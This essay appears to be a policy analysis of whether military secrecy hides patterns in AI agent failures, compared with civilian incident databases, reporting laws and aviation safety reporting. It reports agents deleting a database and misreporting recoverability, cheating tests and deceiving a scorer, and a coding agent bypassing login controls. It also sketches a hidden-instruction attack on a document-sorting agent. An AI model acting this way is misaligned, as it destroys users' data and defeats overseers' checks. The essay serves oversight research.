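Lemkin and Hugging Face noticed the harm to themselves and published within days. In the other three cases, the developer or the press knew something that the public did not, and the earliest events took about three months or longer to come out. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is skewed because the table can include only failures that someone has made public. A failure that a developer has noticed but its victim has not may still be secret.

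### What the incident databases count

Two large public databases collect AI failures of all kinds, but neither was built specifically to count agent failures. The AI Incident Database indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI, and its founders modeled it on similar databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what becomes a numbered incident. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

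The rise does not prove that AI systems failed more often. The AI Incident Database's editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but many were older events they had missed and found while searching news from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans (AI Incident Database, 2026). In the next review, which covered 148 more incidents, the editor said that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo had prompted him to look for earlier cases there. He warned readers not to treat the database's categories as measures of how often particular harms occur (AI Incident Database, 2026). The totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

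The AI Incident Database also defines incidents broadly. In September 2026 it displayed Incident 1677, about gas turbines that xAI was reportedly running without a permit to power a data center. That may well be a harm from the AI industry, but an engineer could not learn from it why agents fail.

The second database is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It gathers news articles automatically, and an AI system summarises them and classifies each event as an "incident", in which harm occurred, or a "hazard", in which it could have. In 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, but the gap comes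 more from the databases' different methods than from AI itself. The trend also depends on the measure, because the monitor's incidents have declined as a share of all AI news.

Automatic collection also preserves errors. The Replit agent told Lemkin that restoring his data was impossible, but he then restored it himself. Yet OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classifying the event. Someone who used the entry to estimate the damage from agent failures would wrongly count the data as permanently lost.

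Military failures enter these databases when reporters learn of them. In November 2025 news organizations reported that drones and other autonomous systems from the defense company Anduril had crashed or malfunctioned in tests and in combat. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* collects the coverage. The OECD's software labeled a story on the Yahoo Finance website a hazard and a story with the same headline on the U.S. News site an incident. It also attributed the crashes to AI because the drones fly autonomously, although a bad motor or a jammed radio signal can also make an autonomous drone crash. A military failure can therefore enter a civilian database with little information about its cause.

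Both collections favor newsworthy failures. An agent that deletes a database and then confesses makes a better story than a thousand slightly wrong parts orders, even if the orders cost more in total and result from a shared flaw that one repair would fix. Coverage also favors well-known companies and the languages that editors or software can search. An analyst can use these databases to find examples of a kind of failure, but not to estimate how often it happens.

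### What companies choose to tell

Some failures become public only because a developer decides to describe them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that the company publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes nothing would have no cases in this part of the catalogue, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

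Developers have an incentive to stay silent, because a company that discloses its failures looks worse than a competitor that does not. Two companies did each share one further case on condition of anonymity. A promise of confidentiality can thus bring out some information from civilian companies, as the safety privilege is meant to do in the armed forces, but customers cannot tell whether the product they use was the one that failed.

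The remaining 18 cases come from METR's own tests. Its researchers found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and kept only the most interesting ones after a quick review. The catalogue is therefore selective even where METR had all the evidence. METR writes that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 transcripts of AI use that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases of what it called scheming, such as deception or ignoring instructions, and the number rose 4.9-fold over the six months, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. The AI Incident Database recorded about half that many incidents in all of 2025, even though it counts incidents of every kind. The two figures use different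 definitions, and transcripts on social media may be incomplete or invented, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of under-reporting. But the comparison suggests that users see many failures that never reach a news article or a database.

The rise is just as hard to interpret, because more people were using agents and more of them may have thought a strange answer worth posting. To work out what share of failures becomes public, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents performed and how many went wrong, including those that nobody noticed. No one has those totals. A developer could estimate some of them from its own logs, but it would have to choose to do so and then to publish the results.

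### What the law requires companies to report

Legislators have started to make some reports compulsory. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers will generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which will start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

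A serious incident under the act involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deletion of Lemkin's database would almost certainly not qualify, though it would raise the question of whether lost data is damaged property, which the military's mishap rules leave open.

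The act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. So a vendor that sells the same agent to a trucking company and a defense ministry still has to report a serious failure at the trucking company if the act covers the product. A failure in a purely military deployment would probably fall outside the act.

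California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without authorization, and death or injury results.
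- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

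Even the Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this list. Nobody was hurt, so mainly the last category could apply. The agents had tried to deceive the test's automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether deceiving the scorer counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

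The incident reports that developers send to the state are not public either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. The most formal part of civilian reporting is therefore more like the military's closed channels than Lemkin's posts. Officials may learn about a failure within days, while other companies that use the same model wait for a summary that may not identify it.

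New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Defense contractors have the same deadline for reporting cyber incidents, although the New York law covers much graver and rarer events.

Neither state can require the Pentagon to report anything, and both laws place the duty on developers. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A contract that forbids a vendor to disclose what happens on a classified network could therefore override the duty to report. In many cases the 15-day reporting period would not even begin, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a vendor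 that cannot see the logs on a classified network may never discover it.

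## The case that secrecy will hide failure patterns

Jason Lemkin was free to post his screenshots, and Hugging Face to publish its own account of the break-in. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that military AI rarely faces outsiders who can publish in this way. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, was giving his own opinion, not the Army's.

His civilian examples are a judge who notices that a chatbot has invented legal citations, and plaintiffs who sue over a hiring tool that discriminates. These people do not work for whoever used the AI, and they can make its errors expensive. In the armed forces, classification keeps independent evaluators away from the data. Anyone who sues may face limits on the government's liability or the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence to protect national security. Judges also tend to defer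 to the executive branch on national security, and officials have reason to describe a new technology as effective and lawful.

Even people with full access often cannot tell whether a military decision was right. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of all civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. Analysts who expect to find a weapons store may read ambiguous evidence as proof of one, and their superiors would rather hear of a success. If a doubtful strike is recorded as correct, an analyst who later searches the files for failures will not find it. Israel's Lavender and Habsora systems helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, and outsiders still cannot establish how accurate the systems were.

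The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 adds pressure to move fast. It treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed. A commander under this pressure has little reason to record an agent's failure. Failures also mostly harm other people, such as taxpayers and civilians near the fighting, whereas a company that deploys a bad tool may face lawsuits and lose customers.

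This case is persuasive about what outsiders will be unable to see, but weaker on what insiders will fail to learn. In one of Sullivan's own examples, a Ukrainian program run by the defense technology accelerator Brave1 lets foreign companies try out weapons in combat and sends them performance data in real time. Developers can evidently learn quickly from a war if the armed forces choose to show them the results. Uncertainty about the right answer would remain even if officials declassified everything. Civilian errors don't always lead to lawsuits, either. The trucking company in the earlier example could have returned its surplus oil filters and told nobody.

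### Near misses in the nuclear forces

Outsiders would matter less if military organizations learned well by themselves. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether they do in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces. These forces should have learned well, because their leaders had plenty of money and knew that a mistake could kill millions. Some researchers held that such organizations can become extremely reliable through discipline, backup systems and learning from error. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, expected serious accidents sooner or later in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leaves little time to intervene. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better.

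Part of his explanation is that the cause of a near miss is often open to interpretation, and the people who interpret it have reputations and budgets to protect. A commander can present a false alarm caught at the last minute as proof that the safeguards work. Operators who expect blame may not report the event. When reports are filed, secrecy keeps other commands from learning what went wrong. Even the engineers who designed nuclear weapons could not see some accident records.

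Two false alarms show how a failure can repeat. In both, operators mistook a simulation for a real attack. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch because exercise data had got into the live warning system.

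The press and Congress soon learned of the 1979 alarm, and NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility. Someone who shares Sagan's view could credit the publicity for that change. But the 1979 alarm was also much more serious than the first, which might explain the change instead. And because it happened 17 years later on different equipment, engineers might have made the second mistake even if they had known all about the first.

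The nuclear forces can also point out that no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. The fear of blame that Sagan describes also exists in organizations with no military secrets. In his account, secrecy matters mainly because it excludes people who might have noticed that a reassuring explanation was wrong.

### The accident report that the Supreme Court did not read

The modern state secrets privilege comes from a lawsuit over a plane crash. On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed near Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

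The Air Force refused. It argued at first that its regulations required accident reports to stay confidential, and later that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The trial judge proposed to read the report in private and decide what the widows could see. When the Air Force refused that too, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld his decision.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment for the widows by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that a judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone. The widows could question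 the surviving crew members instead, as the Air Force had offered. The justices upheld the claim without seeing the accident report. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the dead engineers, came across it online. It gave no technical details of the secret equipment. Investigators had concluded that the plane was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not followed its own technical orders to fit heat shields against engine fires. They also found that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape in an emergency.

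People still disagree about whether the report contained real secrets. The families argued that the Air Force had misled the courts to hide its negligence. The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case in 2003, and a federal appeals court rejected a new lawsuit two years later. The appeals judges thought the Air Force's claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. The bomber was still in service at the time, and a Soviet analyst might have found an account of its faults useful. To win, the families had to prove that officials had deliberately deceived the court. Their failure to meet that demanding standard does not show that releasing the report would have done any damage.

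The technical orders matter most for the question of learning because they show that the Air Force had identified the fire hazard and prescribed a repair before the crash. The widows and the public could not find out that the Air Force had failed to make the repair. A trial might have pushed commanders to check whether other B-29s had their heat shields, though the investigators' own report could have had the same effect.

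More would be known about the cause of a similar crash today, because the 1992 law on aircraft accidents requires investigators to give an opinion on the cause in their final report. That law would not help the family of a civilian driver killed because an agent sent a supply convoy down the wrong road. If the family sued, the government could still claim the privilege.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

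Two cases from 2026 extend the argument to AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military prepared to intercept the ship. Service members were getting ready to board it and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

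According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other open-source information, and classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals. The chatbot drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into an intelligence report and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other. A commander could not have told from its appearance that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

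CNN could not determine whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government system. It may not have been an agent, since a person seems to have carried the output from each step to the next. But the Defense Department's Agent Network is meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds. If an agent wrote and circulated such a report by itself, people would have at least one fewer chance to notice the mistake.

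Officials detected the error only just in time. What they did afterwards is unknown. The episode injured nobody and damaged nothing, so the mishap rules did not require a safety investigation. Any warning to other analysts probably went out on classified networks. A department official told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" but does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

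The public account also lacks the facts an engineer would need. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. The chatbot might have misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, given too much weight to an intercepted message, or made something up, and each error would need a different correction.

The most direct support for the view that secrecy hides patterns is one source's remark to CNN that the episode was not a one-off, and that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community since AI tools became common there. If the earlier cases were known and nobody had warned this analyst, a lesson had failed to spread. But the published accounts give no number, dates or agencies for those cases, and a repeat could have other causes. Intelligence officials told CNN that analysts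 were under pressure to produce reports faster, and other sources worried that some relied on AI answers without checking the underlying information. An analyst in a hurry might have made the same mistake even after being warned about the earlier cases.

The analyst also had no common rule to follow. According to The Indian Express, analysts and officials told CNN that parts of the military and the intelligence community use different systems under different safeguards, with no single set of guidelines. This makes it harder to spot a pattern, because each organization may blame its own tool. Yet the tools may have much in common. A former senior official told CNN that the internal ones were mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick". If so, a fault in a secret system may well affect the civilian version too, and secrecy would deprive civilian users of a warning as well.

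CNN's story appeared roughly three to six months after the event. The Replit case became public faster, but Google's agent failure of May 2026 also did not become public until September.

### Two months on an unclassified network

The second case is the Accenture contractor's coding agent, which WIRED described on October 29, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarizes the account of WIRED's unnamed sources, who said the contractor gave the agent a personal login so that it could write code and create cloud servers. This let it bypass the security controls of the normal login process. The agent also needed an internet connection to work, which gave it a way to send out the passwords and network map it appears to have leaked. TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* calls the leak of the credentials "confirmed", which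 goes further than the other accounts.

Someone eventually identified the problem and closed the gap. The sources told WIRED that Accenture employees had not treated the discovery as urgent, and that the company did not at first report it to the government, despite the 72-hour rule. Accenture says an investigation cleared it, but did not say who carried it out. According to IBTimes UK, the company also left unclear whether it was denying that the agent had been connected and had sent the data. The Defense Department did not comment, so outsiders have no neutral account to compare with either side's.

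If WIRED's sources are right, classification did little to hide this failure, because the network was unclassified. The contractor's business interests may have mattered more. Matt Triner, the founder of an IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors may fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Accenture's contracts with the department are worth nearly $605 million. A civilian supplier may be just as afraid of losing a large customer, but in this case the customer also declines to discuss what happened on its systems.

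Other organizations could have used the details. According to IBTimes UK, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology had already flagged the outside website for a vulnerability that could let attackers plant instructions in a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the vulnerability in this case. WIRED did not name the website, so companies whose agents use it cannot tell from the published account that they should check those agents.

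The failure could also have spread within the department. Developers often test tools on the unclassified network before moving them to secret and top secret ones. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on the unclassified network and then do harm on a classified one. WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

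### A risk that insiders had known for years

A case that didn't involve AI gives clearer evidence that publicity can force a correction. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems. US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised the work, but many lacked the technical skill to judge it. "We’re trusting that what they’re doing isn’t malicious, but we really can’t tell," one of them said.

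The arrangement had existed for nearly a decade. People involved in it said they had warned Microsoft about the risk, and Microsoft said it had disclosed details to the government. Yet the Defense Department's IT agency had trouble finding anyone who knew about the escorts. Soon after ProPublica's report, Microsoft said it had stopped using the engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of other contractors, according to NDTV's *US Lawmaker Presses Defense For Details On Microsoft's Chinese Engineers* (2025).

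ProPublica's reporting thus led Microsoft to end the staffing practice within days, after years of internal warnings had failed to do so. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because Microsoft could simply decide to end the practice, whereas engineers may have to find a cause they do not yet understand before they can repair an agent. ProPublica also exposed a risk rather than a known attack, so nobody had to reconstruct a failure before acting.

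### The cases that did not leak

People who leak military information can lose their jobs or face prosecution, so CNN's and WIRED's sources understandably stayed unnamed. Their anonymity makes their accounts harder to check, and they also decide which events the public hears about. Someone might take these risks to reveal a near-confrontation with China, but hardly anyone would take them to report a catalogue tool that leaves out package sizes, even if dozens of units had the same trouble with it. Leaks are therefore especially unlikely to reveal the small, repeated failures that would be most useful for finding a pattern.

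For the same reason, nobody can estimate the number of hidden failures from the two that leaked, which would be consistent with a handful of failures or with thousands. Neither critics nor the Defense Department can treat the silence about other cases as proof, whether of concealment or that the department's systems work.

Late publication is also weak evidence of whether the department corrected the problem. Officials stopped the boarding months before CNN wrote about it, and someone had closed the gap in the Pentagon environment before WIRED's story appeared. In the months before CNN's story, commanders may have warned every intelligence analyst about the false report or told nobody beyond those already involved.

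Better evidence would be a second failure of the same kind in a different command, after the first command had worked out what went wrong. An investigator would need the dates of both failures, enough of each log to confirm a shared cause, and a record of who received a warning between them. CNN's source may have known of such a case. An inspector general with access to both commands could look for one, but a reporter would need a source in each.

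## The case that closed military reporting works better than public exposure

Defenders of closed reporting can argue that lessons from a failure have to reach the people who run, repair and buy the system, few of whom need public reports to learn them. For example, an inspector general could find a repeated failure by comparing the logs of two commands, without publishing anything. Publicity can also frighten witnesses, and it informs enemies as well as the public.

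The argument is about secrecy from the public. Someone who accepts it can agree that compartments do harm when they keep one program from learning about another's failures, and still think that neither program should disclose its failures publicly. Sagan's history of nuclear near misses is therefore only partial evidence against this view, because many of the barriers he describes were inside the institution.

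### Two lawsuits over confidential testimony

When Lieutenant Machin sued over his B-25 crash, the Air Force's inspector general told the court that safety investigators promised witnesses their testimony would be used only for flight safety and would not leave the service. Without that promise, he wrote, many witnesses would not give fully factual accounts, and investigators might miss the cause. He added that technical experts from the aviation industry, who helped with investigations, could hardly be expected to fault their own employer if its opponents in court could use their reports.

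The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted most of this argument in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). But by the same reasoning it held that the privilege did not cover the mechanics' findings, because mechanics would examine wreckage the same way whether or not a court might later read their reports. The Air Force then offered the reports with the opinions removed, and the judges rejected the offer. Machin could see any conclusion by a mechanic that the propellers were defective, and a trial judge would decide which passages to withhold.

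Investigators can get an agent's complete log without promising anything, just as they can examine wreckage, but they may need to promise something to the people around the agent. Suppose an analyst approved forty of an agent's summaries without opening the sources. The log may show how quickly the analyst approved them, but only the analyst can explain that the shift was short-staffed and that everyone did the same. A vendor's engineer who knows that the company skipped a test is in much the same position as the industry experts in 1963.

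The second lawsuit followed an accident on October 9, 1973, when the engine of an Air Force F-106B failed and Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured as he ejected. Hoover sued the makers of the ejection equipment. Two of them sought the statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute had given to the safety board. When the Air Force refused, the companies requested the statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Air Force in 1984, reasoning that a records request should not give a company what it could not get in a lawsuit. Because the companies had largely conceded that the privilege applied, the Court assumed that it did "without deciding" and did not examine whether it was justified.

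The government had some evidence that promising witnesses confidentiality worked. Two boards question the same witnesses about the same crash, but only one offers confidentiality. At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984), Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and later a justice, called the investigation without confidentiality "a sort of control group". He said that investigators had compared witnesses' statements to the two boards in hundreds of cases, and that the confidential ones frequently contained valuable information missing from the others.

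The justices suggested other explanations. One found it odd that witnesses would say more to the board that did not put them under oath, and the chief justice asked whether one board might ask better questions. Alito thought that unlikely, because both boards consisted of experienced officers with access to the same technical help. The comparison deserves some weight, since the witness and the crash are the same in each pair. But the Air Force made it, and Alito did not say in what share of the pairs the statements differed. The safety board also had first access to the witnesses, and someone who has already told the whole story may give a shorter version the second time.

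In both lawsuits the privilege kept evidence from people who had a strong reason to want it. Machin had to support his claim that a propeller had failed. Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing had to find out whether their equipment had failed or somebody had packed a parachute badly. The Air Force could reply that the companies already had the full record of the other investigation and the factual parts of the safety report, and that they wanted the rest for a lawsuit rather than to redesign their equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner* (1983) added that if the Air Force could not keep its promise of confidentiality, witnesses would tell the safety board only what they told the other investigation. Safety staff would then learn less, with almost no gain in what the public knew.

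That reply is strongest when the safety staff can make the correction themselves, as when an airman has rigged a parachute wrongly. But only the developer can change a commercial AI model. Since contractors rarely get to see the testimony, the developer might learn that an analyst approved a false summary without learning why the analyst found it convincing.

### Reports with the names removed

Civil aviation protects people who report safety problems, but it does not hide most of what they say. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helps pay for the system and can fine these people or suspend their licenses, but it is not allowed to ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA is not allowed to say.

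According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend someone who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. Two analysts screen each report, and one may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes all identifying details from its record, and destroys the original. Anyone can search the database online, although the published reports make up only about 7 percent of those received, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

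Many of the reports concern small faults that no journalist would pursue. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a warning that two charts differed on which way aircraft should circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts. The reporting system cannot order corrections. It can only alert someone who can, and it had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. The catalogue tool's omission of package sizes is the same kind of small fault.

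NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has received more than two million in all. The growth does not prove that protection makes people report, because online forms also made reporting easier and airlines now send in reports electronically from their own programs.

Denmark provides a better test, because it tried disclosure first. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal what was in its reports of safety problems. Operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. Christensen, who was then a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure. In 2001 parliament required aviation staff to report safety problems, forbade the authority to disclose the reports,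 and barred prosecution based on them. Over the next two years flight reports rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old system, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

The fall in reporting is more informative than the rise, because the 2001 law changed three things at once and nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise. The authority was also judging its own system. But the direction is still visible, and *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same reaction elsewhere, with reporting dropping dramatically or stopping when court proceedings or other threats of exposure reach a confidential system.

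In Denmark, more reports helped the authority find a pattern, although more reporting does not automatically make flying safer. Many of the reports described aircraft that had strayed onto a runway or nearly done so. The analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and a lot of training flights. The authority ran a campaign about the problem, and Christensen reports a gradual improvement. The authority also publishes an annual report without names.

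The Danish and American systems support the claim that witnesses need protection, but not the claim that the lesson should be withheld too. A military that wanted only candor could remove the names and publish the rest. It could also promise confidentiality to people who report hazards before a crash, whom the Air Force's rules now exclude. To justify keeping the lesson from the public, defenders of closed reporting need a different reason, such as the risk that an enemy could use it.

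### Orders to report and orders to stop

Lemkin chose to post his screenshots, but another customer might not have. The Defense Department does not have to rely on such choices, because it can order every unit to report an agent's failures, keep its logs and stop using it. The services have long used such powers on hardware, as in the Navy's submarine safety program and the groundings of the Osprey aircraft.

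The government itself pointed out the limits of orders in the ejection case. Alito told the justices that the Air Force could order its members to testify before the boards. It still wanted the promise of confidentiality, because a witness under orders can answer every question without volunteering anything. An order can get investigators a complete log and a completed form, but the analyst's admission about the forty approvals is harder to get that way.

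An order also has to specify what people must report, and the existing categories fit agent failures badly. Denmark's experience suggests that many events can go unreported when no category fits them. When the authority introduced a separate form for air traffic problems, it began to receive reports of a type of event that nobody had reported before, and these made up about 24 percent of the 3,617 reports in 2002. The Danish rules cover any "irregular circumstance" that may have affected flight safety without causing an accident or serious incident. A military rule with similar wording would have covered the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship. Officials could write such a rule quickly, and every unit would have to follow it. Until it exists, the power to compel reports is of little use for this kind of failure.

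The department has the authority to halt an AI tool across all its systems, as its dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered its removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Her memo covered all of the department's systems and networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

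The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An appeals court upheld this use of the act by two votes to one on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the department can therefore also forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it. After the ruling, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

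That law would be poorly suited to stopping an agent that merely works badly. The appeals judges relied on the fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary, and a catalogue tool with a missing field poses no such threat. But the department probably wouldn't need the law to stop its own staff from using a defective product. Rita Lin, a California judge, ruled in August that the government's broader measures against Anthropic were illegal retaliation, but she also called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

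The halt was slow. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27. Breaking Defense found that Davies's first memo moved the deadline to September 2 and a second, in April, moved it to September 29. In March the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old model would take much longer.

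This was a contract dispute, and commanders might accept far more disruption to stop a dangerous fault. Still, a headquarters that depends on an agent during a war has a strong reason to keep it running.

A civilian vendor can sometimes act faster, because it can change or withdraw a model for all its customers at once, though often nobody can force it to. The vendor may not have that option on classified networks. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. The department has to give the order for those systems, and someone must first tell it about the failure.

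### How an opponent could use a failure report

Suppose the Army published a report saying that an agent which sorts captured documents sometimes obeys instructions hidden in them. An opponent could leave behind a folder with a line of invisible text telling the agent to list a full ammunition depot as empty. The report would save the opponent the work of finding the flaw and confirm that it exists in a system the Army uses. If the agent was based on a commercial product, the opponent could buy the product and practice on it.

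Describing a flaw in a company's software can help criminals, so companies often repair it first. This is harder for a military whose repairs have to pass through several approvals and networks. A company can also usually restore a lost database, while an opponent in a war might need to exploit a flaw only once to do lasting damage.

An opponent could also combine a report with other public facts, as with the list of twenty units' supply orders. For example, a test report might say that an agent plans poor routes when it loses its satellite link, a budget document might name the brigades using it, and a local news story might report that one of those brigades is leaving for an exercise in May. Each author may have had good reason to publish, but an opponent who read all three would know which brigade's signals to jam and when. AI makes this kind of search much easier, because it can go through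 thousands of documents that no team of analysts would have time to read.

### Twenty-five years of test reports

The Defense Department used this argument when its test director, Amy Henninger, restricted access on July 30, 2026, to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on how major weapons had performed in tests. The department said that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card the department issues to its personnel and some contractors after a background check.

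The reports had been one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information about large weapons programs. The other is a yearly assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Earlier in 2026, for the first time in more than 20 years, officials had also blocked the public release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter by labeling it controlled unclassified information.

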